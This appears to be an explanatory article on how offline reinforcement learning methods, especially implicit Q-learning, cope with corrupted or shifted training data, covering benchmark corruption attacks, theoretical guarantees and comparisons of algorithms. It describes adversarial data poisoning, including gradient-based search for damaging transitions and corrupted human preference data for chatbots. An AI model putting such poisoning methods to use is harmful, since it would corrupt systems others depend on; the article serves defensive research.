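# Robustness of offline reinforcement learning to noisy and shifted data

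## Offline reinforcement learning, implicit Q-learning, and the kinds of noise and shift

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) trains a decision-making program on a fixed set of recorded experience, with no further interaction with the environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, acting in the environment and adjusting its behaviour to the outcomes. Such trials are expensive in robotics and dangerous in medicine or driving, and these fields often already have large records of past decisions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medical treatment, where symptoms and test results describe the patient's condition and the physician's past choices are the actions.

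An offline learner trains on a fixed record, so mistakes in the record stay there. A sensor may have drifted while it logged a robot's position. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of human raters who score harmful chatbot answers highly, by accident or on purpose. Or the record may be accurate, but the world may have changed since. A program that learns by trial and error would run into the discrepancy and adjust, but an offline learner can't collect new data, so researchers look for training methods that limit the damage.

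### States, actions and values

At each step, the environment is in a state s, which for a walking robot consists of the positions and velocities of its joints. The program takes an action a, such as a set of motor torques, and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s'. One recorded step (s, a, r, s') is a transition, and an offline dataset is a collection of transitions. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

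Most methods reach a good policy by way of two estimates. The Q-function Q(s,a) estimates the return after taking action a in state s, and the value function V(s) estimates it from the state alone. A consistency condition known as the Bellman equation ties them together: Q(s,a) should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, or

r + γV(s'),

averaged over the next states that can follow. This quantity is the Bellman target. If a transition has reward 1, the next state has an estimated value of 50 and γ is 0.99, the target is 50.5, and training moves Q(s,a) towards 50.5.

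The target for Q(s,a) includes V(s'), which is estimated in the same training process. An error in V(s') therefore spreads to Q(s,a), then to the value of s, and then to the targets of all transitions that lead to s. An incorrect reward corrupts the target through r, while an incorrect next state corrupts it through V(s'), because the algorithm uses the value of a state that the action did not lead to.

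### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data

Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this family, sets the value of the next state to the highest Q-value of any action there. The neural network will overestimate some actions that it has no data for and underestimate others, and the maximum picks out the overestimates. Suppose that the dataset contains two actions for some state of the robot, worth 5 and 6, and that the network outputs 12 for a third action that is not in the dataset and would topple the robot. Q-learning then uses 12 in the target for the preceding step. This makes the preceding action look attractive, and the next round of training carries the error one step further back.

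In online training, the program would try the third action, fall over, and lower its estimate of that action's value. Offline, as Levine and colleagues explain, nothing corrects the inflated values, and the errors accumulate over the iterations. Offline training does not always fail this way, and they cite a Q-learning system for robotic grasping that learned effective strategies from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robot improved it considerably.

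Researchers have two usual remedies. One is to keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour, for instance by adding an imitation term to its training objective, so that it seldom chooses actions with unreliable estimates. The other is pessimism, the use of a deliberately low estimate of value where the data give little certainty. Three pessimistic methods serve as comparisons in most of the corruption experiments:

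- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training loss that pushes down the Q-values of actions outside the dataset.
- EDAC trains a Q-ensemble, several Q-functions in parallel, encourages its members to disagree about unrecorded actions, and uses the lowest of their estimates.
- MSG also trains an ensemble, but gives each member its own separate targets and subtracts a multiple of their spread from their average.

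Both remedies reduce performance when the recorded behaviour was poor, because the best policy the data could support may be some distance from that behaviour. Neither helps with poor coverage, where the dataset lacks states and actions that a good policy would visit. No algorithm can be expected to find the rewarding part of the environment if no transition in the data reaches it. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe conservatism as the field's dominant design principle, and object that it leaves little room for improvement in a policy that will keep learning after deployment.

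### Implicit Q-learning, step by step

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), avoids this problem by never evaluating the Q-function at an action outside the dataset during training. The method has three parts.

The Q-function comes from an ordinary squared-error fit to the Bellman target. For every transition in the data, training reduces

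(r + γV(s') − Q(s,a))².

There is no maximum over actions in this expression; the value of the next state comes from a separate network V.

That network has to stand in for the maximum, and here the method uses an expectile. Let u = Q(s,a) − V(s) for a recorded state and action. Training V reduces

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. The squared error thus has weight τ when the recorded action is better than V(s), and weight 1 − τ when it is worse. At τ = 0.5 both weights are equal and V(s) settles at the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9 an action above V(s) pulls nine times as hard, for the same distance, as an action below it, so V(s) moves up towards the best recorded action. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V(s) approaches the value of the best action within the data as τ approaches 1.

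Because the policy has no influence on Q or V, IQL can extract it after their training has finished. IQL trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(βA), where the advantage A = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the state's reference value. With β = 3, the setting for simulated walking robots, advantages of 1, 0, and −1 give weights of about 20, 1, and 0.05. The implementation caps the weight at 100, so at this β all advantages above roughly 1.5 get the same weight. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes more generally that offline learning can improve on its data without explicitly searching over unsupported actions.

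IQL trains both Q and V because applying the expectile directly to the Bellman targets would overvalue actions that occasionally turn out well by luck. For example, if an action leads to a state worth 100 in one case out of ten and to a worthless state otherwise, with no immediate reward and no discounting, its true value is 10. The 0.9-expectile of its outcomes is 50, because the rare good outcome gets nine times the weight. IQL avoids this by fitting Q with a squared-error loss, which averages over outcomes, and applying the asymmetric loss only across actions, when it fits V.

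A small maze shows what the construction gains. The dataset held one optimal route to the goal and 99 routes of random moves. A method that merely estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and then improves on it once found values that faded to almost nothing a short way from the goal. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the true optimal values, because each round of training passes the value of the best recorded continuation one step further back. (The 99 random routes are poor behaviour truthfully recorded, which is a different thing from corrupted data.)

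The same difference appears on *D4RL* (2020), a public collection of datasets that is the standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. Kostrikov and colleagues report total scores of 378.0 for IQL, 303.6 for CQL and 125.3 for the single-improvement method on six tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze. These datasets contain few or no complete good routes, so a policy has to join pieces of several bad ones. On nine walking and running tasks, where good recordings are plentiful, IQL and CQL scored nearly the same, with totals of 692.4 and 698.5.

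In theory, τ should be near 1, but values that high make the fit harder, and Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for walking and running. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data, and 0.7 as a balance between the best recorded actions and the noise of finite samples. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting τ too high lowered IQL's total return by 16.2%.

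### An expectile by hand

Optimism within the data is harmless only if the data are right. Take a state with three recorded actions whose Q-values are 0, 0 and 10. The expectile m is the point where the weighted pulls from above and below cancel. At τ = 0.9 this means

0.9 × (10 − m) = 0.1 × m + 0.1 × m,

which gives m = 9 / 1.1, or 8.18. At τ = 0.5 the same calculation gives the plain average, 3.33.

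Now let an error in the data raise the Q-value of 10 to 50. The 0.9-expectile becomes 45 / 1.1, or 40.9.

| τ | V(s) for 0, 0, 10 | V(s) for 0, 0, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 16.7 |
| 0.7 | 5.38 | 26.9 |
| 0.9 | 8.18 | 40.9 |
| towards 1 | 10 | 50 |

The estimate grows in proportion to the outlier at every τ, and it grows faster when τ is higher. Downward errors have much less effect. If one of the zeros drops to −50 instead, the 0.9-expectile falls only from 8.18 to 3.64. IQL's value function is therefore far more sensitive to data that make an action look too good than to data that make it look too bad.

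The policy step limits only some of this harm. In the example, the action with the inflated value was already the best one, and the cap holds its imitation weight at 100 whether its value is 10 or 50. But V(s) = 40.9 still enters the targets of all earlier transitions. The outcome is worse if the error affects a bad action. If the values are 0, 10 and 50, and the 50 belongs to an action truly worth 0, V(s) rises to 41.8. The good action then has an advantage of −31.8 and a weight of practically zero, so the policy imitates the bad action.

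So a method that avoids unrecorded actions can still follow an outlier among the recorded ones. How often it does so has to be tested, and in the corruption tests IQL withstands most kinds of corruption better than its rivals. One reason for caution about the hand calculation is that with continuous actions, such as motor torques, a dataset contains only one action for each exact state, as Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2022) point out in the conference version of the IQL paper. The expectile then compares actions only because the network generalises across similar states. Many sound neighbours will usually dilute an outlier, but the outlier can also distort their values.

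### Three problems that share the name "distribution shift"

The literature uses "distribution shift" for at least three mismatches, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

The oldest meaning of shift is the difference between the learned policy's behaviour and the recorded behaviour. A policy that improves on the data must act differently from it, so it reaches states and considers actions for which there is little evidence. This happens even when every record is correct and the environment never changes. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with an unusually favourable case, in which the dataset labels every state with the optimal action and the policy learns to copy the labels. If the policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead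 to unfamiliar states where the policy makes more. If the learner can visit new states and obtain labels there, the guarantee grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1. CQL, EDAC, MSG and the original IQL all address this problem.

Data corruption is a mismatch between the records and the environment they are supposed to describe. Random noise or an adversary makes the state, action, reward or next state wrong in some transitions, while the trained policy has to work in the clean environment. Dynamics corruption means that the next states are wrong, so the transitions show false consequences of actions. Yang and colleagues note that the standard remedy of keeping the policy close to the data can backfire when the data is corrupted, because the policy may reproduce the corruption. Large Q-values for recorded actions also become suspect, but pessimistic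 methods guard only against those for unrecorded actions.

Deployment shift is a difference between the environment that produced the data and the one in which the policy is used. For example, a robot may carry a heavier load than it did during recording, or one of its joints may have worn. Ni and colleagues distinguish such changes, which can affect the dynamics, rewards or task, from gaps in the data's coverage of an unchanged environment. The main response to deployment shift is to train the policy for the worst environment within a specified distance of the observed one.

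Dynamics corruption and deployment shift are easy to confuse because in both, the recorded next states differ from what the policy will encounter, but they leave different evidence in the dataset. If corruption affects 30% of the transitions, the other 70% still reflect the true environment, and a method can try to give less weight to transitions that don't fit the rest. After the environment changes, all the transitions may be consistent with each other but out of date, and filtering cannot reveal this. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish training-time robustness, when a method learns from bad data, from testing-time robustness, when a policy learned from clean data encounters disturbances in use. Evidence that a method has one kind of robustness does not show that it has the other.

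### How researchers test robustness to corrupted data

The usual test starts from D4RL datasets for three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Hopper, which has one leg; and Walker2d, which walks upright on two legs. The datasets differ in the skill of the policy that produced them. According to *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the "medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped early, the "medium-replay" data were gathered while that policy was still learning, and the "medium-expert" data combine suboptimal and expert data. Yang and colleagues use medium-replay for their main experiments because they consider such mixed data closer to what one would find in practice.

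The corruption rate c is the share of transitions that the experimenters alter, and the corruption scale ε sets how large the changes are. The main experiments use c = 0.3 and ε = 1.

In the random version, the experimenters add noise to each dimension of a state, action or next state, drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε standard deviations of that dimension. At ε = 1, the noise has a typical size of about 0.58 standard deviations. Small random errors in rewards had done little harm, so they replace the selected rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30.

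In the adversarial version, the experimenters look for the most damaging change within the same limits. They first train an EDAC agent on the clean data. Then, for each selected transition, they run 100 small steps of gradient descent to find the altered state or action to which EDAC's Q-functions assign the lowest value. For dynamics corruption, they search for the lowest-value next state in the same way. Reward corruption needs no search. The attack multiplies the true reward by −ε, so at ε = 1 the reward keeps its size but changes sign. In a mixed test, the experimenters corrupt all four elements independently.

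This attack is strong, but it is not tailored to the method under test because it uses the Q-functions of one particular agent instead of the method's own. The noise is also independent across transitions, so good results in this test do not show that a method can handle a miscalibrated sensor, which shifts all readings the same way and may be harder to handle.

After training, each policy runs in the clean environment. Yang and colleagues let it run ten times, for at most 1,000 steps each, and average the results over four repetitions of the whole training with different random seeds. The result appears as a normalised score:

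100 × (return of the policy − return of a random policy) / (return of an expert policy − return of a random policy).

A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert. Scores can exceed 100 or fall slightly below 0. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135, so a policy with a return of 5,000 scores 42.5, and each point is worth about 124 units of return. Many papers also report the percentage by which a method's score falls between clean and corrupted data. This percentage should be reported with the score itself, because a method may show a small drop only because it learned little from the clean data.

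### Text generation as a decision process

The same vocabulary fits language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next word fragment or, more coarsely, a whole reply, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each continuation. Within a single answer, the next state is certain because it is the old text plus the new fragment. In a conversation, it also depends on what the other person writes back. Levine and colleagues listed dialogue among the uses of offline RL. In their example, a shop's chatbot could learn from logged conversations between customers and human staff, because practice on live customers would cost too much. The feedback comes in three main forms. Logged dialogues carry rewards that may not reflect the quality of the conversation. Preference data consist of pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked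 the better one, sometimes mistakenly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates fresh answers during training and an automatic check, such as a match with a reference answer, determines the reward. RLVR is therefore not strictly offline, but a wrong reference answer resembles a corrupted reward in a fixed dataset because the error persists however many times the model attempts the problem.

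## What can be guaranteed when a fraction of the data is corrupted

A robustness guarantee has to hold for every corruption up to a stated amount, including the most damaging one, whereas a benchmark score only measures how a method performs under the corruption the experimenters chose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how strong such a guarantee can be in offline RL. Their results and the later ones below concern data corruption, not deployment shift.

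### The contamination model

In the ε-contamination model, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from robust statistics, an adversary reads all N clean transitions in a dataset, picks any εN of them, and replaces each with any transition, however different from the original. The learner receives the altered dataset without being told which transitions are false. Here ε is the fraction of transitions that are false. In the benchmark papers, c is this fraction and ε is the size of the noise.

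The measure of success is the suboptimality gap, the expected return of a good comparison policy minus that of the learned policy. Zhang and colleagues assume that episodes last H steps and that the environment is linear, meaning that the expected reward and the next-state probabilities are linear functions of d known numerical features of each state-action pair. A table of states and actions is a special case with one feature per pair, so d is the number of pairs.

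### An error that no method can avoid

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of

d · H · ε.

The tabular case shows why. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, rewards are 0 or 1, and the adversary may alter 0.1% of the data. The rarest pair makes up at most 1% of the data, so an adversary who targets only that pair can alter a tenth of its records and shift its average reward by 0.1. Suppose the rare pair's recorded rewards average 0.6 and another pair's average 0.55. The rare pair's true average may be 0.6, or it may be 0.5 with a tenth of its rewards changed from 0 to 1. The dataset looks the same in both cases, so whichever pair the learner prefers, it loses 0.05 per step in one of them. That loss is 50 times ε, and a policy that stays with the wrong pair incurs it at nearly every step. More data does not help, because the number of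 records the adversary can alter grows with the dataset.

In robust supervised learning, the error from corruption need not grow with the number of features, d. When all samples are used to estimate a single average, an adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of them controls only that fraction of the evidence. But an offline learner has to make a separate estimate for each state-action pair from one mixed dataset, so the adversary can concentrate on a single pair and raise the corrupted share of its data to about dε. Once d reaches 1/ε, for example 100 features at 1% corruption, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible. This limit holds even if the learner can choose in advance how often to sample each pair, and even if the adversary corrupts only the rewards.

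### Robust least-squares value iteration

The matching algorithm is a robust form of least-squares value iteration (LSVI), which works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, it fits a linear function of the features to the recorded rewards. At each earlier step, it fits another to the Bellman targets r + V(s'), where V is the estimate from the following step. The policy takes the action with the highest estimated value at each step.

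An adversary can shift an ordinary least-squares fit by any amount by corrupting a single target. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a robust regression method, whose error stays bounded when an ε-fraction of its samples is arbitrary. The method can be replaced, so a better one would improve the whole algorithm. They also give each step its own random portion of the data, which keeps the errors in the value estimates for later steps independent of the samples in the current fit.

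Suppose the data cover all directions of the feature space, and let ξ measure the coverage of the worst-covered direction. The gap is then at most of the order H³ε/ξ, plus a term that vanishes as N grows. Since ξ can't exceed 1/d, the best case is H³dε, which matches the lower bound except for the power of H. The algorithm doesn't need to know ε here, provided that the regression method doesn't.

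Real datasets seldom have such coverage, and without it the algorithm needs pessimism. It subtracts a "bonus" from each estimate, which in the table case is roughly

H · √(ε / ν(s,a)),

where ν(s,a) is the share of the data that the pair makes up. At ε = 0.01, a pair with a quarter of the data loses 0.2H, a pair with 4% loses 0.5H, and a pair with 1% loses H, the largest return an episode can have. The last deduction is reasonable, since the adversary could have written every record of that pair. The formula also shows why the algorithm needs ε. If the user sets ε too low, some estimates may stay above the truth; if too high, the policy avoids good actions for which the evidence was adequate.

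The resulting gap is of the order H²d√(κε). In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. The guarantee holds against any policy with a finite κ, so with enough data the method competes with the best policy that the data cover. But the error now grows with √ε instead of ε, and at 1% corruption √ε is 0.1 while ε is 0.01. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) still has the √ε rate for corrupted preferences, and so does *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026). The known lower bounds are linear in ε and assume full coverage, so it remains open whether the √ε rate is unavoidable under partial coverage.

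### Why no method can adapt to an unknown ε

Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, no algorithm can both perform well on clean data and degrade gracefully on corrupted data unless the user specifies which kind it has. Their proof uses only a single decision between two actions.

Suppose 10% of the records in a dataset are of action A, all with a reward of 1, and the other 90% are of action B, with rewards averaging 0.5. The data may be clean, with A always yielding 1, or A may always yield 0 and an adversary with ε = 0.1 may have rewritten all its records. The dataset is the same in both cases, so an algorithm whose gap vanishes on clean data must choose A in both, and it loses 0.5 in the corrupted case. Poor coverage of the best action does not explain this loss, because the best action in that case is B, which the dataset covers thoroughly.

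A learner that knows ε may be as high as 0.1 still can't tell which history is true, but knowing this lets it choose B and accept that it may be passing up a better action. An online learner would try A a few times. Balanced data would also help. If half the records were of A, changing the rewards in 10% of the dataset could move A's average by at most 0.2.

The result is specific to this kind of problem. For ordinary robust estimation, *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general technique that removes the need for an upper bound on the corruption with almost no loss of accuracy. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) varied the assumed corruption rate from 0.01 to 0.46 with a true rate of 0.20, and the performance of most estimators hardly changed. Those problems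 involve estimating a single quantity from mostly clean samples, whereas an offline reinforcement learning dataset may contain no clean samples of the action being evaluated.

### Weighting samples by uncertainty

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to nonlinear value functions. The adversary alters rewards and next states while the data is still being collected, so one change can affect the rest of an episode. The paper measures corruption by ζ, the sum over all records of how far the adversary shifts the expected Bellman target. Many small errors can therefore add less to ζ than a few large ones, whereas ε counts every altered record equally.

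The damage a false target does to a least-squares fit depends on its size and on how far the fit can bend at that point. A fit bends easily where there are few other samples to hold it in place. Ye and colleagues therefore divide the squared error of sample i by

σᵢ² = max(1, uncertaintyᵢ / α),

where the uncertainty compares how much two candidate value functions can disagree at that sample with how much they disagree over the whole dataset. In the linear case it is about one over the square root of the effective number of similar samples. With α = 0.1, a sample in a group of 400 has an uncertainty of 0.05 and keeps its full weight. A sample in a group of four has an uncertainty of 0.5, so its σ² is 5.

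Reducing the weight of the four samples makes that region look even less certain, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until no σ² more than doubles in a round. If we ignore a stabilising constant, the σ² of the four samples goes from 5 to 11 to 17 and stops there.

These weights depend only on states and actions, so the method reduces the influence of every isolated sample, whether or not its reward or next state is false. A smaller α reduces the effect of corruption further but discards more information. The theory balances the two by setting α inversely proportional to ζ.

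For n episodes, the gap is at most of the order

H√(ln M / (C·n)) + ζ / (C·n),

where M measures the size of the function class and C the quality of the coverage. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The corruption term is linear in ζ, and Ye and colleagues prove that in linear environments no algorithm can improve on it. With 10,000 episodes and a total corruption of about 100, the corruption costs no more than the sampling error, in order of magnitude. If a fixed share of the records is badly wrong, however, ζ grows in proportion to n and the error never disappears.

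This linear rate does not settle the question of √ε under partial coverage. Ye and colleagues first derive a bound that requires the data to cover only the optimal policy, but its coverage measure includes the sample weights. To remove the weights, they assume that any two value functions that differ anywhere also differ noticeably on the data. In the linear case, this is essentially full coverage. They also leave open the case where ζ is unknown.

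The experiments used UWMSG, which adds the weights to MSG and measures uncertainty by the disagreement among ten Q-networks. It was tested on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with random and adversarial corruption of rewards and of next states. Its average return over the twelve tests was 2,213, against 1,084 for MSG. More than half of that gain came from two HalfCheetah tests. In the one with adversarial corruption of next states, UWMSG scored 4,144 and MSG −87, or about 36 and 2 as normalised scores. In the one with random corruption of rewards, UWMSG scored 7,300 and MSG 4,340, but EDAC scored 7,128 without any weighting, so much of that difference reflects a weakness of MSG. On Hopper with adversarial corruption of rewards, the gain was small, 751 against 651.

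### When only a few features matter

All these bounds get worse as the number of features, d, grows, and they guarantee nothing when d exceeds the number of recorded trajectories. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies environments where only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner doesn't know which. With 10,000 features, 1,000 trajectories and s = 10, a guarantee that depends on s can still be informative.

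Under full coverage, robust LSVI adapts easily: a sparse robust regression replaces the ordinary one, no bonus is needed, and the error is of the order H³s√ε/ξ. The trouble starts when the data cover only the optimal policy. LSVI then needs a bonus large enough for every state-action pair, and since the relevant features are unknown, the bonus has to allow for the worst set of 2s features at each pair separately. Tran and colleagues illustrate this with features that are 0 or 1 at random. Any fixed set of 2s features has s ones on average, but with many features to choose from, nearly every pair has some set consisting entirely of ones. The excess in the bonus grows with the dataset under the usual settings, and the guarantee becomes empty. (This is a failure of the standard proof. Tran and colleagues do not show that the algorithm itself must learn a bad policy.)

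Their remedy is an actor-critic method, which alternates between improving a policy and evaluating it. LSVI chooses its policy after estimating the values, which favours actions whose values are overestimated, so the proof needs the estimates to be low everywhere. The critic instead evaluates a fixed policy. Among the value functions that fit the data closely enough, it picks the one that gives that policy the lowest value at the starting state, and it needs pessimism only there.

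This gives a gap of the order H³√(κsε), with s in place of d, but the regression it relies on is computationally intractable in general. With an efficient regression, the gap scales with the fourth root of ε instead of the square root, so at 1% corruption this factor is 0.32 instead of 0.1. Even then, the critic has to search over sparse value functions, and no polynomial-time method for doing so is known. Tran and colleagues report no experiments.

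### How far the guarantees reach in practice

In a benchmark the experimenters know the corruption rate because they set it, as in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024). The owner of a real dataset could re-check a random sample of records, but this finds only errors that can still be detected, and nobody can re-measure a patient's blood pressure from last March. A cautious guess is tolerable up to a point, since overestimating ε fourfold doubles the bonus. Ye and colleagues avoid having to know ε by tuning α as an ordinary setting. This is easy with a simulator for trying out policies, but an offline learner usually doesn't have one. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence the result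 of training. It measures corruption by the number of altered trajectories or transitions.

Neural networks break several of these assumptions. The linear theory assumes the features are given in advance, but networks learn them during training. Ye and colleagues allow nonlinear functions, but they require the function class to contain the true Q-function and the exact Bellman target of every value function that can arise, which nobody can verify for a network. Their theory also assumes an exact least-squares fit and an exact search over pairs of functions to compute the uncertainty. UWMSG uses gradient descent and ten networks instead, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't apply to it. Yang and colleagues prove a separate theorem for IQL, which is a different algorithm.

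The usual benchmark corrupts 30% of the data (ε = 0.3), so d exceeds 1/ε with only four features, and the worst-case theory guarantees almost nothing. Algorithms can still learn policies on this benchmark because the experimenters choose which transitions to corrupt at random. Random corruption affects only about 30% of the records of a rare action, whereas the adversary assumed in the proofs would falsify all of them.

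## Why implicit Q-learning withstands corrupted data better than most rivals

Yang and colleagues trained six existing algorithms on the same corrupted datasets to see which still learned useful policies. IQL had the best average score, although its designers meant it to avoid actions missing from the dataset rather than to tolerate corrupted data. The comparison covered only data corruption.

### Six algorithms on the same corrupted data

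The tests use the main benchmark settings, with medium-replay data and 30% of the transitions corrupted at a scale of one standard deviation. Each test corrupts one element of one robot's data, so three robots and four elements make twelve tests.

EDAC, MSG and CQL are the pessimistic methods. Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates all recorded actions with equal weight. Sparse Q-learning (SQL), a close relative of IQL, also learns values from recorded actions alone and obtains its policy by weighted imitation. The table gives normalised scores under random corruption, averaged over the three robots for each element.

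| Method | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states | All twelve tests | Drop from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 0.4% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 68.5% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 61.5% |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 42.3% |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 45.0% |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 31.2% |

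Cloning's score dropped by only 0.4%, but half of the tests could not have affected it because it never uses rewards or next states. Random noise in the actions did not hurt it either, probably because errors in opposite directions cancel when the network averages over similar states. Its score was low to begin with because it copies good and bad behaviour alike.

EDAC performed best of the six algorithms when the actions were noisy, but it was close to useless when the states or next states were. Pessimism about unrecorded actions can therefore withstand some kinds of corruption. IQL's lead over CQL comes from its higher scores with corrupted states, actions and next states, since the two score nearly the same with corrupted rewards. Some of the individual differences are also small relative to the variation in the scores. On Hopper with corrupted rewards, for example, IQL scored 69.7 ±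 18.8 and CQL 70.8 ± 8.9.

The percentages depend on which clean run is the baseline. Kostrikov and colleagues reported clean scores for IQL of 44.2 on HalfCheetah, 73.9 on Walker2d and 94.7 on Hopper, an average of 70.9. Relative to that average, IQL's fall to 43.6 is about 39%.

Under adversarial corruption, IQL again had the highest average of the six, 33.1, followed by CQL at 26.6, SQL at 25.8, EDAC at 21.7, BC at 20.5 and MSG at 13.7. But when scores were averaged over the robots, IQL did not come first on any single element. CQL was better with corrupted states (48.3 against 34.4), EDAC with corrupted actions (33.4 against 31.0), SQL with corrupted rewards (59.6 against 57.8), and BC with corrupted next states (23.8 against 9.3). IQL won overall because each of these rivals did much worse than IQL on at least one other element.

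The adversarial tests also show a weakness in imitation. Cloning's average fell from 25.7 under random action noise to 11.6 under adversarial noise. The adversary pushes actions towards those with low estimated values, so the errors no longer cancel out and the policy learns the shifted actions.

Xu and Chen (2025) later repeated part of the experiment in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, running IQL on the same datasets with 30% corruption and three seeds. With randomly corrupted states, IQL scored 21.0 on HalfCheetah, 24.7 on Walker2d and 58.4 on Hopper, close to the earlier 21.4, 27.2 and 52.0. They built on the code of Yang and colleagues and did not rerun the pessimistic methods, so their results confirm IQL's scores but not its ranking against those methods.

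Xu and Chen also corrupted states, actions and rewards together. With random noise, IQL's scores hardly changed from those with corrupted states alone: 20.9, 25.9 and 55.9. With adversarial errors, however, its score on Hopper fell from 41.9 with corrupted states alone to 16.3 with all three corrupted.

### The exception: false next states on Hopper

When 30% of Hopper's recorded next states contained random noise, IQL scored 1.3, barely better than a policy that acts at random. CQL and EDAC scored 0.8 each, but MSG scored 12.4, behavior cloning 19.5 and SQL 24.3. With adversarial corruption, IQL again scored 1.3 on Hopper, and it scored −0.1 on Walker2d. Its scores fell much less on HalfCheetah, to 36.7 with random noise and 26.7 with adversarial corruption.

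IQL's result on Hopper is worse than a mere loss of information would explain. If the corruption had made all advantages roughly equal, IQL would have imitated the recorded actions with similar weights and scored about as well as cloning. Since it scored far below cloning, its weights must have favoured bad actions or concentrated on a small part of the data. In either case the false next states had ruined the value estimates behind the weights. (Yang and colleagues trace the damage to extreme errors in the Bellman targets, and their repaired version of IQL limits the effect of those errors.)

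### Weighted imitation or expectile regression?

Yang and colleagues changed the expectile and the weighted imitation separately to see which accounts for IQL's robustness. They used Hopper and Walker2d and corrupted each of the four elements independently in 10% of transitions, so about a third of transitions contained at least one error.

They compared standard IQL (τ = 0.7) and cloning with three variants:

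- IQL with τ = 0.5, where V(s) is the plain average over recorded actions.
- IQL without the expectile or a separate V. The Bellman target uses Q(s', π(s')), the value of the current policy's own action, and the imitation weight is exp(Q(s,a) − Q(s,π(s))).
- IQL with the expectile but without imitation. The policy is trained to output whatever action has the highest Q-value.

Standard IQL outperformed both variants that kept imitation, so the expectile helps. The variant without imitation scored nearly zero, well below behavior cloning. Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL's robustness comes mainly from supervised policy learning and that the expectile contributes less.

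However, the paper reports no results for these variants on clean data. Even if every record is true, a policy that searches for the highest Q-value will tend to find overestimated actions outside the data, as in ordinary Q-learning. If the variant without imitation also fails on clean data, its collapse is little evidence about the effect of corruption, and the ablation would show only that IQL needs imitation to work at all.

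SQL's results are also difficult for the explanation to account for. SQL uses weighted imitation too, but with randomly corrupted states it scored 4.1, 0.6 and 5.2 on the three robots, where IQL scored 21.4, 27.2 and 52.0. Weighted imitation alone therefore does not ensure robustness. How a method learns the values that set the weights must also matter, but the ablation did not compare how IQL and SQL learn them.

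### A theorem about the imitation step

Yang and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about how much IQL loses when it trains on corrupted data. It starts from the policy that IQL's final step is trying to imitate. With clean data and β = 1, this target policy is

π_E(a|s) ∝ π_μ(a|s) · exp(r(s,a) + E[V\*(s')] − V\*(s)),

where π_μ is the policy that recorded the data, V\* is the optimal value function, and E is the average over possible next states. (The paper omits the discount factor from this expression.) The exponent is the advantage, so the target policy takes the recorded actions and shifts probability towards the better ones. With corrupted data, IQL imitates a different target, π̃_E. This has the same form, but uses the corrupted rewards and next states, and replaces π_μ with π_D, the frequencies of actions in the corrupted dataset.

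The theorem needs these quantities:

- N is the number of transitions, γ the discount factor and R_max the largest possible reward.
- ζᵢ is the largest error that false rewards and next states can cause in the expected Bellman target at record i. The maximum is over all actions and over all value functions between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ).
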